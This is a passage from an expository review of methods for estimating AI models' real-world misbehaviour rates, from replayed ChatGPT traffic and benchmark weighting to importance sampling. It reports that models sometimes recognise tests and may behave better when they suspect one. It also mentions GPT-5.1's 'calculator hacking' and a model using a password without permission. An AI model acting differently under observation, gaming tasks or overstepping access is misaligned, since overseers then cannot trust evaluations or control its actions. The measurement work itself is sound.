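- **Missing traffic.** OpenAI left out users who don't allow it to use their data for improving its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests from other companies' software. People with something to hide may well prefer a temporary chat.
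- **Changing use.** In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week with one model than it did between one model and the next, although OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during those periods.
- **Rare events.** OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at exactly that rate, a random sample of 200,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing no case at all. Estimating anything much rarer takes methods that deliberately look for trouble and then correct for having done so.

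The search for unlisted misbehaviour has had only one success so far. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their search would have discovered it before release. They ran this test in hindsight and on a fairly common behaviour, so it gives little evidence about whether the search would catch a rare one.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate will be too low. Suppose a model fails 10 percent of the time when it suspects nothing and 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test on 27 percent of the prompts. Its measured failure rate will be 7.6 percent. An equally unsafe model that suspects a test more often will rank as safer.

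Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it which ones came from tests. It identified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from conventional tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, so by this measure the simulation was about as convincing as real use. Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment in 27 percent of the samples from one group of tests and 0.02 percent of real conversations. OpenAI's hard prompts also come from real conversations, so they are harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios are.

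Newer models may be better at recognising tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated coding work by its own employees, with another AI model imitating the responses of the tools Astra tried to use. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent when various models did the original work. Astra still had a lower rate of serious misbehaviour than Sol on tasks where neither model had expressed suspicion. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

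### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

Williams and colleagues report that forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 when made from 100,000 WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 when made from recent private data. That is surprisingly good for chats two or three years out of date. But Sheahan and Carroll, who looked at five models, found a wide spread, with 95 percent of the forecasts within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider who forecast 10 cases per 100,000 could therefore say with some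 confidence only that the true rate was between about 1 and 110 per 100,000.

The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64 percent of the time, modestly better than chance. When Sheahan and Carroll used them to rank the five models within each category, the average correlation with the ranking in real use was 0.57. The replay even reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one.

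The errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour that depends on tools or long tasks as for the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3 percent of the sample consisted of a single greeting.

A public set of conversations allows one comparison that no laboratory can make with private data. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

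It is odd that models rank so similarly on everyday chats and on scenarios about deception or sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations but don't know which is right. WildChat may pick up a general tendency towards safety that extends to serious cases. Or ordinary faults, such as giving in too easily or making things up, may determine most of a model's Petri score, in which case neither ranking would reveal much about rare and dangerous behaviour.

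### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI had started publishing forecasts before the study came out. In March, it estimated in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that 99.9534 percent of the model's responses would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 responses. A revised simulation in April gave 36.5. Williams and colleagues later measured a rate of 63.4, so the first estimate was closer.

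OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports both kinds of number. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8 percent of the hard harassment prompts, while the forecast for real use was about 0.056 percent of responses, more than 300 times lower. OpenAI warned that the forecasting method was "still experimental" and that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. The card for GPT-5.5 Instant, published in May, gave hard-prompt scores but no forecast for disallowed content.

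By July, the harassment forecast in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had fallen to 8.6 per 100,000, from 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. Most of the drop must come from changes in how OpenAI measures the rate, because it found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it simulated both with the same software and the same conversations. The company writes that the measurement changes also made it infeasible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly against what happened after release, and that it will prioritize such checks in future cards.

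The comparison between the two models is more trustworthy than either model's estimated rate, because an error that affects both simulations equally cancels out. OpenAI forecast that sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of responses, and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. It used a 10 percent significance threshold and did not correct for testing many categories, so one or two such changes could easily be due to chance.

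OpenAI has not published forecasts consistently since then. The contents list of an August OpenAI update on GPT-5.6 has an entry for hard prompts under disallowed content but none for a forecast. In September, the main safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card again gave hard-prompt scores for ChatGPT, but the only simulation they reported was of coding work inside OpenAI. Across 54,218 replayed tasks, the judge flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as using a password without permission. OpenAI cautions that these rates are a better guide to the risk inside the company than to the risk to its customers, who use the model for other things.

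## Weighting benchmark failures by how often such requests occur

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, and the public ones are old. It is easier to multiply a model's published failure rate on a kind of request, taken from a benchmark, by the published frequency of that kind of request, taken from chat logs. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, after reviewing 210 safety benchmarks.

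Of those benchmarks, 166 (79 percent) rely mainly or solely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. Yu and colleagues object that such a proportion measures resistance to particular prompts, although people often present it as the probability of unsafe behaviour. For each category of request, they would also report

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

This is the q × h term of the weighted average for the deployment rate, with the failure rate on benchmark prompts in place of h.

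### Claude 3 Haiku as an example

Yu and colleagues apply the formula to 20 models, including Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench. The prevalences are the rates at which a classifier flagged users' messages in each category, taken from *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Estimated failures per 100,000 messages |
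|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

(A shorter table in the paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence. The inputs printed there would give 900 failures for sexual content and 150 for violence, which match neither printed result. The figures above follow the fuller table in the appendix, where the arithmetic works.)

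Haiku refuses sexual and violent requests about equally often, but the estimated number of failures is almost ten times as high for sexual content because WildChat's users asked for it far more. Sexual content accounts for 90 percent of the estimated failures across the four categories.

Yu and colleagues write that the weighting preserves model rankings, but it can change the ranking when categories are combined. Rankings within a category stay the same because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number. With equal weights on the four categories, Claude 3 Opus fails 14.9 percent of the time and the smaller Llama 3 model 17.1 percent. With WildChat's weights, Opus fails on about 2,000 messages in 100,000 and Llama on about 1,370, because Llama refuses more of the sexual requests. A company whose customers never ask for sexual content would want the equal-weight ranking or,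 better still, one weighted by its own traffic.

The smallest numbers in the table are also the least certain. The published self-harm rates are all consistent with a set of 90 prompts, which would mean Haiku failed two. Two failures in 90 are compatible with an underlying failure rate of about 0.3 to 8 percent, or 0.1 to 4 failures per 100,000 messages. Claude 3 Sonnet failed none of the self-harm prompts, so its estimate is zero however common self-harm requests are.

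All of these models are old. Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024*, a page of results for individual prompts, now covers 66 models and lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well.

### Do models fail equally often on real requests?

The formula is right only if a model fails as often on real requests in a category as on the benchmark's prompts for it, which is doubtful. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) had language models write prompts with a clearly risky intent and then reword them to work better against safety-trained models. The rewording probably makes models less likely to refuse these prompts than most real requests. But real users may hide their purpose or build up to it over several messages, which AIR-Bench's single prompts don't test.

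*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the wording of prompts from two other benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This is weaker evidence against the formula than it sounds, because most real messages are harmless and would differ from requests for bomb recipes in any case. A proper test would compare the benchmark prompts only with real requests for the same kind of harm.

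In a preliminary analysis, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that results on adult content agreed fairly well across benchmarks, but results on hate, harassment and violence could not be compared straightforwardly. Two researchers who use the same traffic data but different benchmarks could therefore get quite different estimates for hate.

The two halves of the formula also use different meanings of "failure". AIR-Bench gives ambiguous responses a middle grade, but its refusal rate counts only full refusals, so the formula treats every ambiguous response as a failure. The prevalences include every message the classifier flagged, whether or not a model should refuse it. Someone who writes about wanting to hurt themselves needs a supportive response, which the formula would count as harmful because it isn't a refusal.

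WildChat allows a rough check because it contains the chatbot's responses as well as the users' messages. For four versions of GPT-3.5, the formula predicts failures on 3.3 to 4.4 percent of messages. The classifier flagged 5.18 percent of the responses in WildChat, which came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. These figures are close, but a flagged response isn't necessarily harmful. Sexual content accounts for most of the predicted failures, so the check provides little evidence about the rarer categories. It is also the easiest possible case, because the prevalences and responses come from the same conversations.

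OpenAI's hard prompts about hate, from the previous section, give a less encouraging result. If the formula held for them, dividing the failure rate on the prompts by the failure rate in real use would give one over the prevalence of such requests. That ratio was 1,026 for GPT-5 and 118 for GPT-5.2. For the formula to hold for both models, such requests must have become almost nine times as common between them, which is hard to believe.

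### Hard prompts within a category

Weighting by category corrects the mix of categories and leaves the mix of prompts inside each one as the benchmark's makers chose it. Suppose one message in 100 asks for help with fraud. Of these requests, 95 percent are plainly worded, and the model fails 1 percent of them. The other 5 percent are cleverly disguised, and it fails 40 percent of those. Its true failure rate on fraud requests is

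0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

which means 29.5 harmful responses per 100,000 messages. Now suppose that half of a benchmark's fraud prompts are disguised. The model fails 20.5 percent of them, and the formula gives 205 harmful responses per 100,000. The estimate is seven times too high even though the prevalence of fraud requests is exactly right.

If q is a category's share of real requests, f is the failure rate on the benchmark's prompts in that category, and h is the failure rate on real requests in it, the error in the total is the sum of q × (f − h) over all categories. Better traffic data makes the estimates of q more accurate but doesn't bring f closer to h.

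Smaller categories would help if they separated easy prompts from hard ones. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which rewrites benchmark prompts in different styles, groups prompts in a similar way. Rewriting failed more often on hard prompts, so the new set had too few of them. To correct for this, the researchers sorted the original prompts into ten groups by models' average performance on them and gave each group the weight it had in the original benchmark. They could do this because they had the original benchmark and every model's score on it. To match real traffic, a tester would instead need the shares of easy and hard requests among everything users send. Finding those shares means running models on a sample of real requests, and a tester who can do that may not need the benchmark.

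Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. This makes sense for harms that a benchmark leaves out. But the failure rate on a set of hard prompts can be hundreds of times the rate in real use, so it isn't a lower bound on that rate.

### Old and unrepresentative traffic

WildChat's conversations are more than two years old, and its users were anonymous, which may have appealed to people who didn't want erotic requests linked to their own accounts. The classifier flagged 6.05 percent of WildChat messages. It flagged 0.16 percent, a rate 38 times lower, in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to make public. If sexual requests were rarer by the same factor, Haiku's 1,150 failures per 100,000 messages would fall to about 30.

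Newer logs also have problems. The latest version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily traffic in the later months and used only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid activity that didn't look like real conversation.

The order of the categories can change as well as their size. *sharetrawl*, another collection of publicly shared conversations, has 12,564 flagged for misinformation and 1,921 for sexual content. Misinformation isn't among the four categories that Yu and colleagues weight, so their formula would miss the most common problem in that collection. Platforms also differ, with 4.13 percent of ChatGPT conversations flagged and 10.37 percent of Grok conversations. The difference could come from the users, the chatbots or what people choose to share.

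Small decisions about categories matter almost as much. Yu and colleagues use WildChat's rate for hate (0.14 percent) and leave out its rate for harassment (0.70 percent), although AIR-Bench's category includes both. Adding the two rates, ignoring any overlap, would raise Haiku's estimate from 7 failures per 100,000 messages to about 41.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and say they want to show a qualitative effect, not estimate risk precisely. The bias doesn't undermine their main point that equal refusal rates can accompany very different numbers of harmful responses, but which category ranks highest depends on the logs used.

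### When requests depend on the model

The formula assumes that prevalence is the same whichever model users talk to. But people react to refusals. Suppose 1,000 users each make a risky request, a strict model has an 80 percent chance of refusing each attempt, and every user who is refused tries again, up to three attempts in all. The users send 2,440 risky messages and get 488 harmful responses, compared with 200 if each had tried only once.

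A laxer model that refuses half the time would get 1,750 risky messages from the same users and give 875 harmful responses. With a fixed prevalence, the formula would give it 2.5 times as many harmful responses as the strict model. The true ratio is 1.8, because users try more often with the strict model.

The error can go the other way if users leave. People who want erotic stories may give up on a strict chatbot and move to a lax one, which lowers the prevalence of such requests on the first and raises it on the second. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, so its prevalences reflect what those models would and wouldn't do, and nobody knows what the same people would have asked Claude 3 Haiku.

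### From failures to a yearly copyright bill

Yu and colleagues go a step further and estimate what failures might cost. Their example is a chatbot with 1,000 daily users that runs on GPT-4 Turbo and sometimes reproduces copyrighted text. They multiply five factors:

| Factor | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on copyright requests that use a jailbreak | 0.6% | HarmBench |
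| Share of messages that are such requests | about 1% | Jailbreaks in WildChat |
| Chance that a failure leads to a lawsuit or payment | about 0.2% | US lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
| Messages per year | 3.65 million | 1,000 users sending ten a day |
| Loss per case | $31,591 | US statutory damages, 2011–2020 |

Multiplying the first two factors by the number of messages gives 219 infringing responses a year. Multiplying that by the enforcement rate gives 0.44 legal cases, which cost about $14,000 at the given loss per case. Yu and colleagues round the factors to powers of ten and get $10,000. They call the result illustrative, and most of the factors could be far off.

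The 1 percent is the share of WildChat messages, on any subject, that matched well-known jailbreaks (9,845 out of 1,039,785). Judging by the jailbreaks' names, most were for sexual content. If only one in 100 of the matching messages concerned copyright, the yearly bill would fall to about $140. Yu and colleagues note that the estimate could also be too low, because people can ask for copyrighted text without a jailbreak.

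The enforcement rate is probably much too high. It is 3,944 federal copyright cases a year divided by roughly two million takedown notices. A takedown notice means that someone has already found the copy and complained, whereas a chatbot's response usually appears on only one person's screen. If the platform in the example had a million daily users, it would face 438 cases a year at this rate, a ninth of the federal total.

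The loss per case, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. It is the average of the awards on a logarithmic scale, which is close to a typical award. An expected bill requires the ordinary average, which a few very large awards pull up. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about $400,000, or 13 times the figure used. The yearly bill would then be nearly $180,000, with the other factors unchanged.

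These corrections don't reliably cancel, so a company shouldn't put the $10,000 in its budget. The calculation is still useful for deciding which number to improve first. The share of copyright requests could be off by a factor of 100, and until that is narrowed down, measuring GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate to another decimal place would be a waste of effort.

### Equal failure rates and unequal numbers of users

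In a third example, Yu and colleagues tested current chatbots on mental-health conversations with simulated American teenagers. A language model rated the responses on a scale designed for therapists. For conversations about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the "Good" standard 12.5 percent of the time. But the estimated monthly burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model as for the Anthropic model.

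To get the burden, the researchers first estimate the number of conversations:

conversations per month = teenagers who ask AI for mental-health advice × conversations per teenager × platform's reach × share about this problem

They then multiply each test scenario's severity by how far the model's response fell short, average these products over the scenarios, and multiply the previous result by that average. ChatGPT's reach is 59 percent and Claude's is 3 percent, so ChatGPT has about 20 times as many of these conversations.

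ChatGPT had 20 times as many conversations as Claude but only 14 times the estimated burden, so Claude's estimated burden per conversation is about 1.4 times ChatGPT's, even though their below-standard rates are identical. Unlike a pass/fail rate, the burden accounts for how far each response falls short and how serious the scenario is. A health agency deciding where to intervene first would start with ChatGPT because its total burden is larger. A parent choosing between the two chatbots would compare the burden per conversation instead, and on these figures would slightly prefer ChatGPT.

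The inputs are rough. Reach counts a teenager who opened Claude once the same as one who uses it every night. The share of conversations about suicide attempts comes from a survey of how many teenagers have attempted suicide, and those teenagers may talk to chatbots about it often or never. The figures for a third model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, are inconsistent. Its printed reach is 10 percent, but its 14,000 monthly interactions imply about 18 percent, or 23 percent if the interactions column counts only below-standard ones.

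### Adding severity

Multiplying each category's frequency by the average severity of a failure gives an expected harm:

expected harm = q₁h₁s₁ + q₂h₂s₂ + q₃h₃s₃ + …

Here s is the severity, in whatever unit the evaluator chooses. Of the 210 benchmarks, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the levels in just 14.

An evaluator who can't defend exact severities can calculate the severity ratios at which the priorities would change. On the Haiku figures, violence overtakes sexual content if one violent failure is at least ten times as bad as one sexual failure. The ratio is about 170 for hate and about 1,000 for self-harm. Many people would consider instructions for an attack more than ten times as bad as an erotic story, so sexual content, which dominates the frequency table, may lose first place after even a modest adjustment for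 severity.

Numbered levels need the same care. In the teenage example, experts converted four levels of need into severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The top level therefore counts ten times as much as the second-lowest. If the severities were equally spaced, it would count only three times as much, and models that do badly in mild cases would look worse by comparison.

Averages can mislead here too, because models may fail mostly on the mild requests in a category. Suppose half the requests have a severity of 1 and the model fails 20 percent of them, while the other half have a severity of 100 and it fails none. The average failure rate is 10 percent and the average severity is 50.5, so multiplying the averages gives an expected harm of 5.05 per request, but the true figure is 0.1. Yu and colleagues avoid this error in the teenage example by multiplying severity and shortfall within each scenario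 before averaging. However, if the model failed even one in 1,000 of the severe requests, the expected harm would rise from 0.1 to 0.15, and a benchmark with 18 prompts per category would almost certainly miss those failures.

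## Estimating low rates from deliberately chosen prompts

Choosing prompts for what they reveal about a model distorts the estimate of its failure rate, but drawing them at random uses most of the testing budget on prompts the model handles safely. Testers can address both problems with a method from survey statistics. They give the more useful prompts a higher chance of selection, draw at random which ones to send, and then correct for the unequal chances with *inverse-probability weighting*, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952.

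### Inverse-probability weighting

Each failure counts as one divided by the prompt's chance of selection. If a prompt had a one in ten chance, a failure on it counts as ten, because on average the draw left out nine prompts like it. For a pool of N prompts,

estimated pool rate = (sum of 1/π over the prompts that the model failed) / N

where π is a prompt's selection probability. Take a prompt that the model fails with probability p. The chance that the tester both selects it and sees a failure is π × p, and the failure then adds 1/π to the sum. On average the prompt adds π × p × 1/π = p, whatever the value of π. The estimate is therefore right on average for any selection probabilities above zero.

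Weighting can't make up for prompts that had no chance of selection. In the earlier worked example, the tester left out 920 such prompts, so weighting could recover only 8 of model C's 71 expected failures. An ordinary adaptive test has the same flaw because it picks each item by a fixed rule. The tester can fix this by drawing each item at random, with a higher probability for informative items and at least a small probability for every other item.

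### A weighted test of 100 prompts

A tester who can run 100 of the 1,000 prompts in the pool might draw 40 easy prompts, 40 discriminating ones and all 20 very hard ones. This is *stratified sampling*, which draws a fixed number of prompts at random from each group.

| Kind of prompt | In the pool | Tested | Chance of selection | Each failure counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 40 | 4.4% | 22.5 |
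| Discriminating | 80 | 40 | 50% | 2 |
| Very hard | 20 | 20 | 100% | 1 |

Model B fails about 16 of the discriminating prompts and 18 of the very hard ones, so its raw failure rate is 34 percent. After weighting, these failures count as 32 and 18. The easy prompts add 0.9 on average, for a total of 50.9 failures in 1,000 prompts. This gives the correct rate of 5.09 percent.

The next table compares this design with two others. All three give the right rate on average and differ only in their standard errors, which the table shows in percentage points.

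| 100 prompts | A (true rate 2.69%) | B (5.09%) | C (7.10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random draw | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 90 easy, 8 discriminating, 2 very hard | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 40 easy, 40 discriminating, 20 very hard, weighted | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

For model B, the weighted design cuts the standard error from 2.2 points to 0.8. A simple random draw from a much larger pool with the same mixture would need about 800 prompts to match that standard error.

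For model C, the weighted design is worse than a simple random draw. C fails 5 percent of the easy prompts, which the tester expected every model to pass. A sample of 40 easy prompts will contain about two failures, and each one moves the estimate by 2.25 points. Over repeated samples the estimates still average 7.10 percent, but any single estimate could be far off.

C also has a 13 percent chance of passing all 40 easy prompts. The estimate would then be about 2.6 percent, and the usual formula, which uses only the observed responses, would give a standard error of about 0.4 points. The same problem affects B. Its standard error is 0.8 points only because B fails one easy prompt in a thousand, and a tester who saw no failures on 40 easy prompts couldn't know that. The tester could say with 95 percent confidence only that B fails fewer than about 7 percent of easy prompts, and failures at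 that rate could add another 6.5 points to the pool rate.

The most accurate division of the budget depends on the model. Jerzy Neyman showed that the number of prompts from each group should be proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the results within it, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a failure rate p. This rule gives 39 easy, 53 discriminating and 8 very hard prompts for B, and 87, 10 and 3 for C. A tester who knows little about a new model can use the middle design in the table, which matches the pool's proportions. This design is more accurate than a simple random draw for all three models.

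Weighting can also turn a result from the pool into an estimate for a target distribution, if the tester knows how common each kind of prompt is there. In the earlier example where 99 percent of real requests of this type were easy, the tester would weight the observed failure rate for each of the three kinds of prompt by that kind's share of those requests. The same 100 responses would then give estimates that average 0.6 percent for B and 5.2 percent for C.

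A developer can apply the method to its own traffic. For example, suppose a million responses include 100 harmful ones, and an automatic filter flags 10,000 responses, including 90 of the harmful ones. Human reviewers have time to label 20,000. If they label a random 20,000, they will find about two harmful responses, and their estimate of the total number of harmful responses will have a standard error of 70. If they label all the flagged responses and a random 10,000 of the rest, the standard error falls to 31. All of the remaining error comes from the ten harmful responses the filter missed, because each has about a 1 percent chance of being sampled and counts as 99 if it is.

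### Predicting the responses nobody collected

Inverse-probability weighting uses only the new model's own responses. Older models' results can make the estimate more accurate, as long as the tester corrects for wrong predictions. The one correction method that kept an advantage on stronger models in the study by Zhang and colleagues works this way. It is a form of augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). The tester draws items at random and uses older models' results to predict the new model's result on every item in the pool. Then

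estimate = average result on the sample + (average prediction for the pool − average prediction for the sample)

Suppose a model fails 8 percent of 50 random prompts. The predicted failure rate averages 6 percent for those 50 and 9 percent for the whole pool, so the sample was probably easy, and adding the 3-point difference raises the estimate to 11 percent. If the predictions are worthless, this correction averages about zero over many samples. Bad predictions therefore make the estimate less accurate but don't push it consistently up or down.

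Zhang and colleagues had results from at least 84 models on each of their 19 benchmarks. In one experiment, they held out a random quarter of the models and calibrated on the rest, repeating this 100 times. In another, they calibrated on the weakest half and tested on the top 30 percent, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a better model. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true benchmark scores, in percentage points.

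| Method | Items | New models like the old ones | New models better than the old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 50 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 50 | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Item response theory | 50 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| AIPW | 50 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of a random sample | 100 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Regression presumably did so badly on better models because the calibration data contained no scores as high as theirs. The IRT method, which shortened safety tests also use, lost its advantage too. AIPW still beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for better models, but with 200 items its advantage for those models shrank to 2 percent.

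Zhang and colleagues write that a plain random sample beats every other method if it has twice as many items. Their average errors support this for better models (3.1 points, against 4.0 for AIPW) but not for similar ones, where regression with 50 items had a smaller error than a random sample of 100. Doubling the sample is still sensible when testing a model that may be safer than its predecessors, because it needs no calibration data and doesn't rely on the new model behaving like earlier ones.

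### Active testing

AIPW draws its items at random. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, combined adaptive selection with a correction for bias. They wanted to evaluate image classifiers when labels were expensive, as they are when an expert has to judge each response. Their method needs a *surrogate*, a second model that predicts how badly the model under test will do on each item:

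1. Use the surrogate to predict the error on every remaining item.
2. Draw the next item at random, with probabilities proportional to the predicted errors.
3. Label the item and, if affordable, retrain the surrogate with the new label.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then average the errors with weights that undo the unequal probabilities.

The weights also account for the pool shrinking as the test goes on. If every remaining item is equally likely to be chosen at each step, the weights all equal one, and the method reduces to ordinary random sampling.

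With perfect predictions, a single item would give the exact answer, because an item with twice the error would be twice as likely to come up and would count half as much. Real surrogates are far from perfect, but active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler image datasets and about half as many on a harder one. Without the weights, the method clearly overstated the models' errors. Kossen and colleagues also gave every item a minimum chance of selection, so that a bad prediction couldn't produce a very large weight.

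Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation the method needs enough to make it practical for language models. They set up the surrogate once by showing it a few labelled examples, and found that a model with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of one ten times larger. On text-classification tasks, such as recognising hate speech, the typical error was 32 percent lower than with random sampling. They also devised a way to estimate the error from a single run. Their 95 percent intervals contained the true error only 88 percent of the time, so a careful user would widen them a little. Active testing did badly in one case, which the researchers traced to many wrong labels in the dataset.

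The weights caused more trouble when the models had to write out their answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the 2025 method to four benchmarks of this kind and found that it did no better than random sampling on any of them. They attribute this to the weights on individual items. When the surrogate is confident about an item that is hard for the tested model, the item is very unlikely to be selected, but if it is selected, its large weight can make it dominate the estimate. Model C's failures on easy prompts have the same effect in the invented pool.

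Their remedy is stratified sampling. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the researchers sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. They sample at random within each group, taking somewhat more from groups where the surrogate is less consistent. Under their formula, a question in one group can be at most about 1.7 times as likely to be drawn as a question in another, compared with 22.5 times in the weighted test of 100 prompts above. The gains are also modest. The mean squared error fell by up to 28 percent, which corresponds to a typical error about 15 percent smaller, and the method saved 23 percent of the labels on average.

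These studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful. A safety tester could expect similar savings only if a surrogate predicted harmful responses about as well as it predicted correct answers. The savings would be largest for harms that other models share.

### When no failures appear

Weighting reduces the number of prompts needed to estimate failure rates of a few percent. Many of the rates that matter in deployment are thousands of times lower, so a test of ordinary size will usually find no failures.

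Seeing no failures in n independent random trials still limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. A tester who sees no failures in 2,000 trials can conclude that the rate is probably below 0.15 percent. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 responses per model typically contain no failure, but that this does not mean the rate is zero.

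To show that a rate is below one in a million, the tester needs three million trials without a failure. Even a model that meets this standard will often fail the test. A model with a true rate of one in two million has only a 22 percent chance of passing, and a model with a rate of one in ten million has a 74 percent chance. Measuring the rate takes far more trials than showing that it is below a limit. A standard error of 10 percent of the rate requires about 100 failures, or about 100 million trials if the rate is one in a million.

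The limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Three million random messages from ordinary users give a limit for ordinary use, but three million responses to one prompt give a limit for that prompt alone.

### Rare responses to a single prompt

A prompt that looks safe after one response may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests when it generated the most probable word at each step. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 percent of them.

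The 74 percent isn't a failure rate in the usual sense, because even a request with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful response has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one harmful response over 10,000 tries. The number of tries can also affect rankings. Llama and the similar-sized Qwen2.5-7B switched order after about 1,000 responses per request.

To measure such small probabilities with fewer responses, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, which applies inverse-probability weighting to responses instead of prompts. They make a less safe version of the model, collect its responses, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

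weight = probability under the original model / probability under the less safe version

Suppose the original model responds harmfully to a request once in 10,000 times and the altered version once in 10. Among 500 responses from the altered version, about 50 will be harmful. If each of those has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 responses from the original model, a tester would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful responses.

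The altered version must have some chance of writing every harmful response that the original could write, just as every prompt in a pool must have some chance of being selected. In the researchers' tests, the method matched direct sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many responses. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers don't have for most commercial models.

Other methods published in 2026 make different trade-offs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and regularly shift effort towards half-finished responses that look more likely to end in the failure. In the opening example of *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, researchers measured how often a failure occurred where they had made it common, then inferred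 its rate where it is rare. This took 4,096 responses, about 87 times fewer than direct measurement, although the paper attributes part of the result to luck.

Even a precise probability for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for another. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword most of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the most harmful rewording. The first estimate is too low to check with 10,000 direct samples, but even if it were far off, the difference would still be huge. Testers who want to estimate a deployment rate therefore need many wordings, in the proportions that users type them. For that purpose, sampling one response to each of 10,000 requests is more useful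 than sampling the same request 10,000 times.

### Extrapolating to more queries than anyone can test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, try to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. They start from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The method relies on a regularity in the highest of these probabilities:

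1. Draw test queries from the same distribution as the queries in deployment.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
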